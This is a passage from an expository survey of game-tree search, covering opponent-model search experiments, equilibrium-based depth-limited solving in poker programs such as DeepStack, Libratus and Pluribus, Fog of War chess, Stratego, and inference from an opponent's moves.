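His own proposal, probabilistic opponent-model search, mixes several types of opponent. Each type $\omega_i$ is a minimax player with a known evaluation function, and the searcher gives each type a probability. If type $\omega_i$ would choose reply $m_i$, then a position where the opponent is to move has the value

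$$v(P)=\sum_i \Pr(\omega_i)\,v(P_{m_i})$$

One of the types always uses the searcher's own evaluation function. In the example, that type would reply to A with the move worth 4. If the searcher thinks there is a 30% chance of facing this type and a 70% chance of facing one that chooses the 8, then A is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8, and the searcher plays it. If the searcher is certain that the opponent shares its evaluation function, the method becomes minimax. Including the searcher's own function also partly protects against positions the searcher overrates, which were the most serious problem in experiments with the original method.

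### Early tests in kalah and checkers

Slagle and Dixon made the first attempt to go beyond minimax in this direction in 1970. Their program gave a bonus to positions in which the player to move had several good moves, on the idea that extra options are useful when the scores are unreliable. The size of the bonus can differ between the two sides, which makes this at most an implicit opponent model. Donkers reports that in kalah, with a search of only two plies, the method beat minimax by an average of 0.21 stones, while giving plain minimax one extra ply gained 1.61 stones. He cautions that results from such a shallow search are hard to generalize.

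Carmel and Markovitch tested M* in checkers tournaments with a one-level model. They varied how much the players differed in search depth and evaluation function, and they also gave M* incorrect models. With a correct model, M* beat minimax, and its advantage grew as the players became less alike, but incorrect models could hurt its play.

The scoring in these experiments made minimax easier to beat. According to Donkers, both players used the same evaluation function, which included a small penalty for the total number of pieces on the board, so both sides scored better with fewer pieces. Minimax treats one side's gain as the other's loss, so it wrongly predicted that the opponent would try to keep pieces on the board. The opponent model corrected this mistake, which would not exist if the scores were zero-sum. He thinks a non-zero-sum game in which each player knows what the other wants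 would describe the situation better.

A searcher also needs a way to obtain its model of the opponent. Carmel and Markovitch wrote a program that learned an opponent's search depth and evaluation function from its past moves. With only a few examples, the program built a model that agreed with the opponent almost perfectly, provided that it started with a list of all the features the opponent used and that the opponent never changed. A human player who adapts during a match meets neither condition.

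### When a correct model makes play worse

Donkers ran a tougher test in Lines of Action, a board game in which each player tries to connect all of their pieces into one group. In each match, the players played 60 games, two from each of 30 starting positions with colours reversed. The searcher knew the opponent's evaluation function exactly, and there was no time limit, so the extra computation for opponent-model search did not matter.

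In one tournament, the searcher used a trained neural network as its evaluation function. The opponent used a simple formula that rewarded pieces near the centre.

| Search depth of both players | Searcher's result with minimax | Searcher's result with opponent-model search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | 28–32 | 29–31 |
| 3 plies | 42–18 | 24–36 |
| 4 plies | 39–21 | 14–46 |
| 5 plies | 42–18 | 14–46 |

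At three plies or more, a clearly winning player became a losing one when it knew the opponent's evaluation function. Two more tournaments used other pairs of evaluation functions. Across all three tournaments, opponent-model search did slightly better than minimax at two plies but worse in seven of the nine matches at three plies or more.

In the example with moves A and B, suppose the searcher's score of 8 is a mistake and the position is really worth only 2 to the searcher. An opponent with better judgement chooses the reply that leads there because it is good for the opponent. The searcher has predicted the reply correctly but misjudged the resulting position. Minimax avoids this error because it uses the lower score, and so rates A at 4 however much it overrates the other reply. Opponent-model search uses the 8, so its rating of A rises with the size of the mistake.

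So taking the minimum in minimax protects the searcher from some of its own errors as well as from the opponent. This protection is missing from the argument that a depth-limited searcher loses little by replacing the minimum with a model of the opponent.

Donkers sorts the errors that matter into four types:

| Type | Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| I | The searcher overrates a position that the opponent would allow | The searcher aims for a bad position |
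| II | The searcher underrates a position that the opponent would allow | The searcher settles for its next-best option |
| III | The opponent thinks a position is better for itself than it is, and so allows it | The searcher can gain a great deal |
| IV | The opponent thinks a position is worse for itself than it is, and so avoids it | The opponent settles for its next-best option |

Errors of types II and IV do limited damage because the second-best position is usually nearly as good. A single error of type I or III can be very large. Donkers therefore proposes a condition he calls admissibility. The searcher's evaluation function must be better than the opponent's, and the searcher must never overrate a position unless the opponent also overrates it for the searcher. An opponent who makes the same mistake will usually avoid the position, so the searcher won't reach it.

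The condition is hard to check because it refers to the true values of positions, which neither player can calculate. Donkers suggests building the opponent's function by removing some knowledge from the searcher's own, such as the ability to recognize a certain kind of threat. This would give an admissible pair, but it would not make the real opponent match the model.

### Queen against rook

A perfect evaluation function satisfies the condition because it never overrates a position. Donkers tested this case in the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. His program played the losing side, with the rook, and used a database that gave the exact value of every position. Its opponent was Crafty, a strong chess program, which played without the database. The queen's side could force the capture of the rook in 31 moves, so the task of Donkers's program was to prolong the game or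 reach a draw, which the rules allow after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

The program used opponent-model search only to choose between equally good defences. The model predicted moves in the first 1 to 11 plies of the search, and the program played 20 games from each of two starting positions at each setting. From the first position, games lasted 37.4 moves on average without the model and between 39.1 and 42.2 with it. From the second, they lasted 40.3 moves on average without the model, and the model made them significantly shorter at seven of the eleven settings.

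These opposite results are strange because the two positions become mirror images after the first moves, which were the same in every game. Donkers suspects a quirk in Crafty's evaluation function. The statistical tests may also overstate the significance of the results, since many games followed the same moves for a long time. After 40 plies, the 240 games from the second position had produced only about 80 different lines. The model rarely changed the result. There were 14 draws in 440 games with it and one in 40 games without it. Perfect evaluation removes errors of type I, but this experiment gives little reason to think that it makes opponent-model search reliably useful.

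Opponent modelling may be more useful against people. In earlier experiments with the same ending, Peter Jansen's program used general knowledge about human mistakes to choose its defence, and sometimes played a theoretically worse move as a result. It did better against people than programs that always defended optimally.

### Bao

The largest tests used bao, an East African game without draws in which players move and capture stones on a board of 32 holes. In *Opponent-Model Search in Bao*, Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2004) ran seven tournaments of 2,000 games each between five players with evaluation functions of different quality. The player called North always used minimax with a six-ply search. The player called South used a different method in each tournament. When South used opponent-model search, it had access to North's evaluation function and predicted only North's next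 reply.

Even when South uses North's evaluation function, its six-ply search stops one ply short of where North's search reaches on North's turn, so South could still mispredict the reply. In some tournaments, South therefore predicted the reply with a seven-ply search, which matched North's search almost exactly.

| South's method | Depth for South's own scores | Depth for predicting North | South's wins out of 2,000 |
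|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 6 | – | 986 |
| Minimax | 8 | – | 1,265 |
| Opponent-model search | 6 | 6 | 999 |
| Opponent-model search | 8 | 6 | 1,197 |
| Opponent-model search | 6 | 7 | 1,057 |
| Opponent-model search | 8 | 7 | 1,367 |
| Opponent-model search, only between moves with equal minimax values | 6 | 6 | 1,074 |

The totals add up the results for all five evaluation functions. If the games were independent, chance alone could easily produce differences of up to about 60 wins between two rows.

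Opponent-model search with no other advantage did about as well as minimax. Matching North's depth exactly helped a little, but much less than searching two plies deeper. When South searched eight plies deep and still predicted North's reply with the shallower search, it won fewer games than minimax at the same depth. Combining the deeper search with the almost exact prediction did best, winning 102 more games than eight-ply minimax.

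That gain has to be weighed against the extra search time. In the other experiments, opponent-model search took about as much time as one extra ply. In bao, two extra plies of minimax added 279 wins, or roughly 140 each. The tournaments did not include nine-ply minimax, and the ninth ply might add fewer wins than the seventh or eighth. Still, South might have won just as many games by ignoring the opponent's evaluation function and searching deeper, as happened in Slagle and Dixon's kalah test.

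Donkers and colleagues concluded that opponent-model search works reliably only if the searcher has more time or other resources than the opponent and uses them to improve prediction or control risk. In the preface to his thesis, Donkers wrote that "its applicability is clearly less than expected previously." His experiments support this for two-player games between programs. In those experiments, the searcher had perfect knowledge of the opponent's evaluation function, which a real player almost never has.

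### More than two players

The case for modelling is stronger in games with three or more players. In a two-player zero-sum game, a searcher with correct scores can ignore what the opponent prefers and still be sure of the minimax value. With three players, the searcher's result can depend on another player's preferences. Suppose the second player must choose between an outcome that gives the three players 7, 3 and 0 points and one that gives them 0, 3 and 7. The second player gets 3 either way, so a perfectly rational second player could choose either, leaving the first player with 7 or 0. The first player could assume that the other two will combine against it, but that only guarantees 0.

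Nathan Sturtevant and Michael Bowling argued in 2006 that strong play against unknown opponents in such games requires opponent modelling. When it is unclear which of several moves an opponent prefers, their algorithm, soft-maxn, passes the whole set of possible results up the tree instead of predicting a single one. They also described how to infer an opponent's style of play from its moves, so that the searcher can narrow the set during the game.

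## Playing an equilibrium when positions have no fixed value

A player can also choose a strategy without predicting the opponent. As in matching pennies, an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game secures at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. If the rules favour neither side, or the players swap sides between games, a player who follows such a strategy does not lose on average. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that every earlier superhuman program for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker came from trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than trying to find the opponent's weaknesses.

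*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes equilibrium play in these games as perfect defence. The players don't need to choose the same equilibrium, because if each plays a strategy from a different one, the two strategies still form an equilibrium.

Depth-limited minimax search approximates an equilibrium in chess, but in poker it can fail even if every score it uses is exactly right.

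### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each arrangement is an equilibrium. If the drivers follow different equilibria, they collide.

The same problem arises in zero-sum games with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Players who each work out an equilibrium alone will probably not end up evenly spaced.

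Finding an equilibrium is also harder outside the two-player zero-sum case. No known algorithm finds one in reasonable time for every two-player game that is not zero-sum, and adding players makes the problem no easier. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal and aimed for a program that consistently beat strong humans.

### Rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes

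Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a small game to show why ordinary search fails when moves are hidden. The game is rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets two points instead of one whenever either player shows scissors. To draw it as a game tree, let the first player choose secretly and the second player choose without seeing the first move. The first player's payoffs are:

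| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, each player shows rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent using this mix, rock earns 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0. Paper and scissors also earn 0.

Now suppose the first player searches one ply ahead and scores each position by its equilibrium value. All three positions score 0, and so does every mixture of them. The search has no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture to showing rock every time, although the two are very different against an opponent who adapts:

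| First player's mixture | Value in the one-ply search | Average result against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always scissors | 0 | −2 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| One third each | 0 | −1/3 |
| 40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors | 0 | 0 |

The scores correctly give the values of the three positions against an opponent who keeps playing 40–40–20 whatever the first player does, so a better evaluation function would not help. But a real opponent who notices that the first player always plays rock will switch to paper.

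Minimax fails in a different way, because it assumes the worst reply at each position. It answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so it values the three moves at −1, −2 and −2 and plays rock. But the second player could only reply this way by seeing the first player's hidden move. The three positions belong to one information set, so the second player has to give the same reply at all of them, and the best reply depends on how often the first player chooses each move.

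In a game of perfect information, the opponent can see which position has arisen and respond to that position alone, so it has a fixed value that a search can pass back up the tree. In a game with hidden information, a position's value depends on what the searcher would have done in other positions that look the same to the opponent.

### Solving the whole game in advance

Poker programmers first avoided the problem by computing a strategy for the whole game before play. Their main tool is counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program plays against itself and keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done.

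Suppose that in the doubled-stakes game the program shows rock and the opponent shows paper. Rock earned −1, while paper would have earned 0 and scissors 2, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 3 for scissors. In the next round, the program chooses each move with probability proportional to its positive regret, so it plays paper with probability 1/4 and scissors with probability 3/4. In a larger game, it keeps separate regret totals for each information set. The strategy may fluctuate from round to round, but in two-player zero-sum games its average over $T$ rounds approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

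The main test for these methods has been heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player has two private cards, the dealer reveals shared cards between four rounds of betting, and players can bet as much as all their chips. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, which earlier programs reduced to about $10^{14}$ by treating similar hands and similar bets as identical. In 2015, one such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand (91 mbb/g). The big blind is a forced opening bet.

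To do better, a program needs to analyze its current situation in more detail by searching during play. It usually cannot search to the end of the game, so it needs a substitute for the missing position values.

### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown, Sandholm and Amos keep the depth limit but give the opponent one more choice when the search reaches it. The opponent picks a strategy for the rest of the game from a short list, and this choice determines the value of the position. The opponent must make the same choice at all positions in an information set.

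In the doubled-stakes game, if the list contains only the 40–40–20 mixture, every strategy for the first player scores 0, as before. If the list also contains "always paper", the search rejects "always rock", which now scores −1, but still accepts "always scissors". Once the list contains "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", only the 40–40–20 mixture avoids a loss, and the search finds it.

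For poker, the method works as follows:

1. Before play, the program computes a rough equilibrium for the whole game, called the blueprint.
2. It prepares several ways for the opponent to continue. One is the blueprint itself. Others might be copies of the blueprint with the probability of folding, calling or raising multiplied by ten and all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to one.
3. During play, it builds a tree down to the depth limit and estimates what each continuation would earn there against the searcher's blueprint.
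4. It solves this smaller game, in which the opponent chooses both its moves within the tree and its continuation at the depth limit.

Brown and colleagues prove that, with an exact equilibrium as the blueprint and a long enough list of continuations, this yields part of an equilibrium for the full game. The proof needs a list far too long for poker, but even a short list gives the opponent many strategies. An opponent who chooses among ten continuations separately at each of 100 information sets has $10^{100}$ possible combinations.

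They measured the effect in a shortened form of hold'em, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The opponent opened with a bet of three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the precomputed strategy. The search was more exploitable with one value per position than rounding the bet to a size the strategy included, but with 16 values it was nearly as good as if the strategy had included the bet from the start. Solving to the end of the game would have needed a tree about 10,000 times larger.

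They also built a program for full two-player hold'em, Modicum, and tested it against two leading programs that play from precomputed tables. Positive numbers are wins for Modicum, in mbb/g:

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only, no search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

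Search with a single value per position, the method that fails in rock-paper-scissors, still eliminated most of the blueprint's losses to Baby Tartanian8. Despite its flaw, such a search can help in a game where many decisions depend on more than concealment. Adding the extra continuations turned a small loss to Baby Tartanian8 into a small win. Against Slumbot, the margins of error for the two kinds of search overlap.

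Brown and Sandholm used a similar search in Pluribus, their program for six-player hold'em. At the depth limit, every player, including the searcher, chooses among four strategies for the rest of the game: the blueprint and three versions of it biased toward folding, calling and raising.

### Values that depend on beliefs

DeepStack, a poker program by Moravčík and colleagues, keeps one evaluation at the depth limit but replaces the position being scored with everything both players can see, together with the probability that each player holds each possible hand. Poker players call these probabilities a range.

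For the doubled-stakes game, such an evaluation function is short enough to write out. After the first move, the second player's belief about it is the first player's mixture. If the first player shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, then the value to the first player is

$$V(r,p,s)=\min\,(\,p-2s,\;\; 2s-r,\;\; 2r-2p\,)$$

The three terms are the first player's average results against rock, paper and scissors. This value is at most 0 and equals 0 only at 40–40–20. A one-ply search that maximizes $V$ over mixtures therefore finds the equilibrium, which no search over fixed position values could do.

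In poker nobody can write such a function, so DeepStack uses a neural network. Moravčík and colleagues trained its main networks on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations. The network takes in the shared cards, the size of the pot and both ranges, and returns a value for each hand each player might hold. To choose an action, DeepStack builds a tree a few actions deep and solves it by counterfactual regret minimization. Each round of solving changes the players' strategies and hence their ranges at the depth limit, so DeepStack runs the network again. It plays one action from the solution and discards the rest.

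These ranges come from the strategies that the program computes for both sides, not from a particular opponent's past play. DeepStack can therefore estimate what the opponent may hold without an opponent model in the sense of the previous section.

If the network's values are off by less than $\varepsilon$, and each decision uses $T$ rounds of solving, then DeepStack's exploitability is below

$$k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

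where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants for the game. This is the counterpart for hidden information of the $2\varepsilon$ bound on depth-limited minimax, and it has a similar weakness, because nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for full-size poker. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes in order to act within five seconds, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut voids the theorem.

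Belief-dependent values take a lot of computation. Brown and colleagues report that a network for hold'em needs more than 2,000 input numbers and returns more than 1,000, while the one they tried in Modicum took 34 and returned four. DeepStack needed over a million core hours before play (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour), and Modicum needed 700. But Modicum needs a reasonable blueprint, while a program with belief-dependent values can learn without one.

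Brown, Bakhtin, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, did this with a program called ReBeL, which learns its values by playing against itself. ReBeL's theoretical guarantee requires it to use the same search algorithm in play as in training. Student of Games removes that restriction, and its search expands the tree unevenly, toward the lines of play that matter most.

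Student of Games also uses one method to play games with and without hidden information. In poker, it beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g. It won 55% of its games against the best earlier program for Scotland Yard, a board game about catching a hidden fugitive. In chess, it was stronger than a 2016-era Stockfish with one second per move. In Go, it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, a program that assumes perfect information. Schmid and colleagues suspect that solving for mixed strategies is less efficient than ordinary tree search when nothing is hidden.

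### Solving part of a game safely

A program that searches several times during a hand can also end up with a bad strategy for the whole game if it solves each part separately. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that the best strategy in one part of a game can depend on the strategy in parts that play never reaches.

In a simplified form of Kuhn poker, for example, the searcher always holds the Queen, and the opponent is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. Each player puts in one chip, and the opponent may then bet another. If the opponent does not bet, the higher card wins. If the opponent bets, the searcher can fold and lose one chip, or call and either win or lose two.

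In equilibrium, the opponent always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack a third of the time, and the searcher calls two-thirds of bets. Three-quarters of bets therefore come from the King, and calling earns $\frac{3}{4}(-2)+\frac{1}{4}(2)=-1$ on average, the same as folding. So a searcher who solves the situation from scratch, even with the correct belief about the opponent's cards, may decide always to fold. But an opponent who expects this can bluff with every Jack, which raises the searcher's average loss from a third of a chip to a full chip per hand.

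Safe solving prevents this by remembering what each of the opponent's possible hands could earn under the old strategy. The new strategy may not let any of them earn more:

$$v_{\text{new}}(I)\;\leq\; v_{\text{old}}(I)\qquad\text{for every opponent information set } I \text{ at the start of the subgame}$$

If the searcher calls with probability $c$, a bet earns the opponent $1-3c$ with the Jack and $1+c$ with the King. Under the old strategy, these bets earned −1 and 5/3. Keeping the opponent from earning more than that requires $c\geq 2/3$ for the Jack and $c\leq 2/3$ for the King, so the searcher must keep calling two bets in three. In a large game, the constraints usually allow a wider choice of strategies, and the program uses that choice to improve on a rough blueprint.

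Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player hold'em in 2017, repeated this procedure as each hand went on. Brown and Sandholm call this nested solving. Whenever the opponent bet, Libratus could build and solve a new subgame starting from that exact bet. If the blueprint lacked that bet size, the new solution was meant to leave the opponent no better off than after a bet the blueprint included. Libratus followed its blueprint for the first half of the game and searched only in the second, where it could solve to the end and needed no values at a depth limit. DeepStack uses the same safety principle from the first action, storing its own range and a value for each hand the opponent might hold.

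| Program | Opponents | Result | Computing before play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Top professionals, two-player hold'em | Won by 147 ± 77 mbb/g | Millions of core hours |
| DeepStack | Professionals, two-player hold'em, 44,000 hands | Won by a statistically significant margin | Over 1,000,000 core hours |
| Modicum | Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot | Won by 6 ± 5 and 11 ± 9 mbb/g | 700 core hours |
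| Pluribus | Elite professionals, six-player hold'em | Won about $5 per hand, at $1 a chip | 12,400 core hours |

Facebook AI reported that Pluribus won about $1,000 an hour against five human players. Brown and Sandholm put the cost of its blueprint at about $144 in rented computing. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* says it needed only two processors and 128 gigabytes of memory during play. The equilibrium guarantee does not cover six players, so it does not explain Pluribus's success.

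### Fog of War chess

Poker hides relatively little information. A hold'em player can have only 1,326 different hands, so a program can list every combination that matters. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. In *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) estimate that a player often cannot tell which of a million possible positions is the real one, and sometimes which of a billion.

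The methods used in poker need a still larger set of positions, covering what each player might think the other might think, and so on. In Fog of War chess, this set can contain $10^{18}$ positions. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions that have nothing obvious in common but belong to the same set because nine steps of this reasoning connect them.

Their program, Obscuro, follows the chain only part of the way. It keeps a list of all the positions consistent with what it has seen and samples a few hundred of them each turn. It also reuses its calculations from the previous turn, but drops a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled that position out. It then alternates between solving the resulting game for an approximate equilibrium and extending the tree. The method has no general guarantee, because a dropped position could in principle affect the right decision.

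At the depth limit, Obscuro uses scores from Stockfish, which are calculated as if both players could see the whole board. These are the kind of fixed position values that fail in rock-paper-scissors. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge the problem and suggest using several continuation strategies to address it. Obscuro nevertheless won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength, and beat the top-ranked human 16–4 on consumer hardware. The solved part of the tree probably accounts for most of the immediate concealment, so the scores only need to cover what is left.

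Obscuro also randomises less than it would under the equilibrium it computes, choosing among at most three moves. It scored 70% against a version without this restriction. That opponent wasn't trying to exploit predictable moves, so the test could show the benefit of dropping weak moves but not the full disadvantage of being easier to predict.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, then tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, learned the game by self-play and used essentially no search. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

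*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a much stronger program called Ataraxos. One network learns to choose moves through self-play, and another learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. For each decision in its main match, Ataraxos sampled possible arrangements of those pieces and played out 1,000 continuations of 40 plies, using its move-choosing network for both sides. It then averaged the network's scores for the positions reached and shifted its move probabilities toward the better moves, with a penalty for straying far from the network's original probabilities.

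Ratings for several versions show why the penalty is needed:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with guesses that assume the opponent moved at random | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's strategy | 1733 |

Without the penalty, the program played far worse with search than without it. The continuations assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos's own network, and Sokota and colleagues found that search without the penalty adapts to quirks of that network that other opponents do not share. This is the same mistake, on a larger scale, as treating the opponent's 40–40–20 mixture as fixed. The penalty limits the damage but also the benefit, since the search amounts to a single extra step of training. Sokota and colleagues expect that a better algorithm could keep improving with more computation.

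Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, whom a veteran of the world championships calls the best Stratego player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

Simpler self-play methods have also produced strong results. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using only wins and losses as feedback. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

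### Weak opponents and traps

The main objection to equilibrium play is that it wins too little against weak opponents. In the doubled-stakes game, the 40–40–20 mixture averages 0 even against someone who always shows rock, while a player who noticed the habit could win a point every round by showing paper.

But the habit may be a trap. Once the player has settled on paper, the opponent can switch to scissors and win two points a round, so each round of scissors wins back the points lost in two rounds of rock. No such trap works against a player who keeps to the equilibrium mixture. Brown and Sandholm add that, outside small games, existing methods for exploiting opponents needed too many observations to compete with humans. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents.

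Rock-paper-scissors also makes the objection look stronger than it is in most games. Every move is part of the equilibrium mixture, so no move is a mistake against it. In poker or chess, a player can make moves that lose to an equilibrium strategy even when the opponent does not try to punish them. Obscuro scored 97% through strong general play, without studying its opponents. At the 2025 Stratego world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees without adapting to any of them. In poker, where the size of the win matters, a player who exploited opponents' mistakes might still have won more per hand, and these matches do not measure that difference.

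The reply also has a weakness, because only an exact equilibrium strategy is completely safe. Moravčík and colleagues cite tests of four poker programs that had precomputed approximate equilibria, including top entrants in a 2016 competition. A simple attacking program with access to their strategies could beat each by over 3,000 mbb/g, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Programs that search during play have done much better in such tests. Modicum beat one attacking program by 570 ± 42 mbb/g, and Student of Games beat another by 434 ± 9. These attackers used only a limited set of bets, so a more sophisticated one might still win.

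When a game is too large for exploitability calculations, matches against determined humans provide some evidence of how exploitable a strategy is. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win, but over 20 games he found no weakness that he could use repeatedly.

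## Reading the opponent's moves as evidence of what it knows

In poker, a bet gives the other player evidence about the bettor's cards. In chess, both players see the whole board, but one may have found a tactic that the other has missed, and that player's move can then be evidence that the tactic exists.

Depth-limited minimax ignores this evidence, because it gives a position the same score however the players reached it. If the opponent chooses a reply that the searcher had scored as a mistake, the searcher only raises its estimate of its own position.

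### A surprising move as evidence about the position

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that a player with limited foresight should ask why the opponent allowed a position. If the opponent's move seems surprisingly bad, the opponent has probably seen something the player has not. If it seems surprisingly good, the opponent is probably stronger than the player thought.

Ngo therefore proposes to score a position on the condition that the opponent chose to enter it. If $V$ is the result the player can expect from a position and $m$ is the opponent's move that led there, the player should use

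$$E[\,V \mid \text{the opponent chose } m\,]$$

instead of the plain estimate $E[V]$. He compares this to the Glosten–Milgrom model of share dealing, in which a dealer sets prices knowing that some customers are better informed. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110, one customer in five knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. Someone who asks to buy is then more likely to be a customer who knows the share is worth 110, and its expected value given the request is 102. The dealer should ask 102, although the share was worth 100 on average before the customer spoke.

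In chess, suppose the opponent leaves its queen where the searcher can take it for nothing, and the searcher sees no danger. The numbers here are only illustrative. Before the move, the searcher thought there was a 5% chance that the position contained a trap of this kind. An opponent who has a trap offers the queen 90% of the time, and an opponent who has none leaves it there by oversight 2% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

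$$\Pr(\text{trap}\mid\text{offer})=\frac{0.05\times 0.90}{0.05\times 0.90+0.95\times 0.02}=\frac{0.045}{0.064}\approx 70\%$$

Offering the queen is much weaker evidence of a trap if the opponent was already losing, because players with nothing better to play try desperate moves. An opponent without a trap might then offer the queen 30% of the time, and the same calculation puts the probability of a trap at $0.045/0.330$, or about 14%.

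Suppose that a searcher who takes the queen wins 95% of the time if there is no trap and 10% of the time if there is one.

| What the searcher takes into account | Chance of a trap | Chance of winning after taking the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 5% it started with | 5% | 91% |
| The opponent had good alternatives | 70% | 35% |
| The opponent was already losing | 14% | 83% |

If declining the queen leaves the searcher with a 60% chance of winning, it should decline when the opponent had good alternatives. It may also be right to decline when the opponent was already losing, since the searcher might then win 90% of the time by ignoring the queen, compared with 83% by taking it. This agrees with Ngo's advice to play solidly when ahead, even if that narrows the lead, and to choose complicated lines when behind.

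The inference has little effect when the player can see everything that matters. Ngo notes that if a player sees a checkmate in one move, the opponent has far more likely blundered than prepared something clever. The searcher in the queen example would also benefit from searching deeper before deciding, which might reveal the trap or rule it out.

### Why an unlimited player would not need the inference

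One reply to Ngo was that he was trying to solve a different problem from the one minimax solves, because minimax without a depth limit would already handle all of these cases. This is correct. A player who has searched the whole tree knows the minimax value $v(P)$, and then

$$E[\,v(P)\mid \text{the opponent chose } m\,]=v(P)$$

for every move $m$. In nim-5, a player who finds three matches on the table can take them all without wondering why the opponent left them.

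Ngo accepted the point and revised his claim from saying that minimax is incomplete to saying that it cannot account for many elements of good strategy for bounded agents (players with limited computing power). His argument therefore concerns depth-limited search, where the score is an estimate and the opponent's choice may carry information that the estimate lacks.

Even an unlimited player may have another reason to learn from the opponent's moves, because the opponent's past mistakes can show how to get more than the minimax value. The earlier nim-5 example, in which the opponent moves at random, is one such case.

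Ngo also pointed out that a chess engine's score reflects how likely the engine is to win from a position against itself, which may be very different from a player's chances against the actual opponent. Another participant in the discussion suggested a definition that takes the actual opponent into account. List the programs $p$ that the opponent might be, and average over them:

$$\sum_{p}\Pr(p\mid\text{moves so far})\;E(\text{moves so far},\,p)$$

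Here $E$ is the player's expected result if it knows it is facing program $p$, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. Taken literally, this sets the value too high, because the player does not know which program it faces. In the queen example, an opponent with a trap and an opponent without one are two programs. A player who knew which it faced would decline against the first and win 60% of the time, and would take the queen against the second and win 95% of the time. With a 70% chance of a trap, the average is about 70%. A player who does not know has to make one choice for both, and the best it can do is decline and win 60% of the time. The player should average each move's results over the possible opponents first, and then pick the move with the best average.

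### A short centipede game

Game theorists have argued about the same kind of inference in games small enough to solve completely. A surprising move in such a game can still reveal something about the player who made it, even though it cannot reveal a tactic that the other player overlooked.

*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) uses a four-turn centipede game between two players, here called Ann and Bob. At each turn, the player to move can stop the game or continue.

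| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at turn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops at turn 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann stops at turn 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob stops at turn 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

At turn 4, Bob prefers 4 to 3 and stops. Ann, expecting this, prefers 3 to 2 and stops at turn 3. Bob then prefers 2 to 1 at turn 2, and Ann prefers 1 to 0 at turn 1. By backward induction, Ann stops at once, and both players do worse than if they had continued to turn 3 or beyond.

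Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) derives the backward-induction outcome from common knowledge of rationality. In a four-turn game, the players need only a few layers of this knowledge. Bob stops at turn 4 if he is rational. Ann stops at turn 3 if she is rational and knows that Bob is. Bob stops at turn 2 if he is rational and knows that Ann is rational and that she knows he is. Ann stops at turn 1 if she is rational and knows all of this about Bob.

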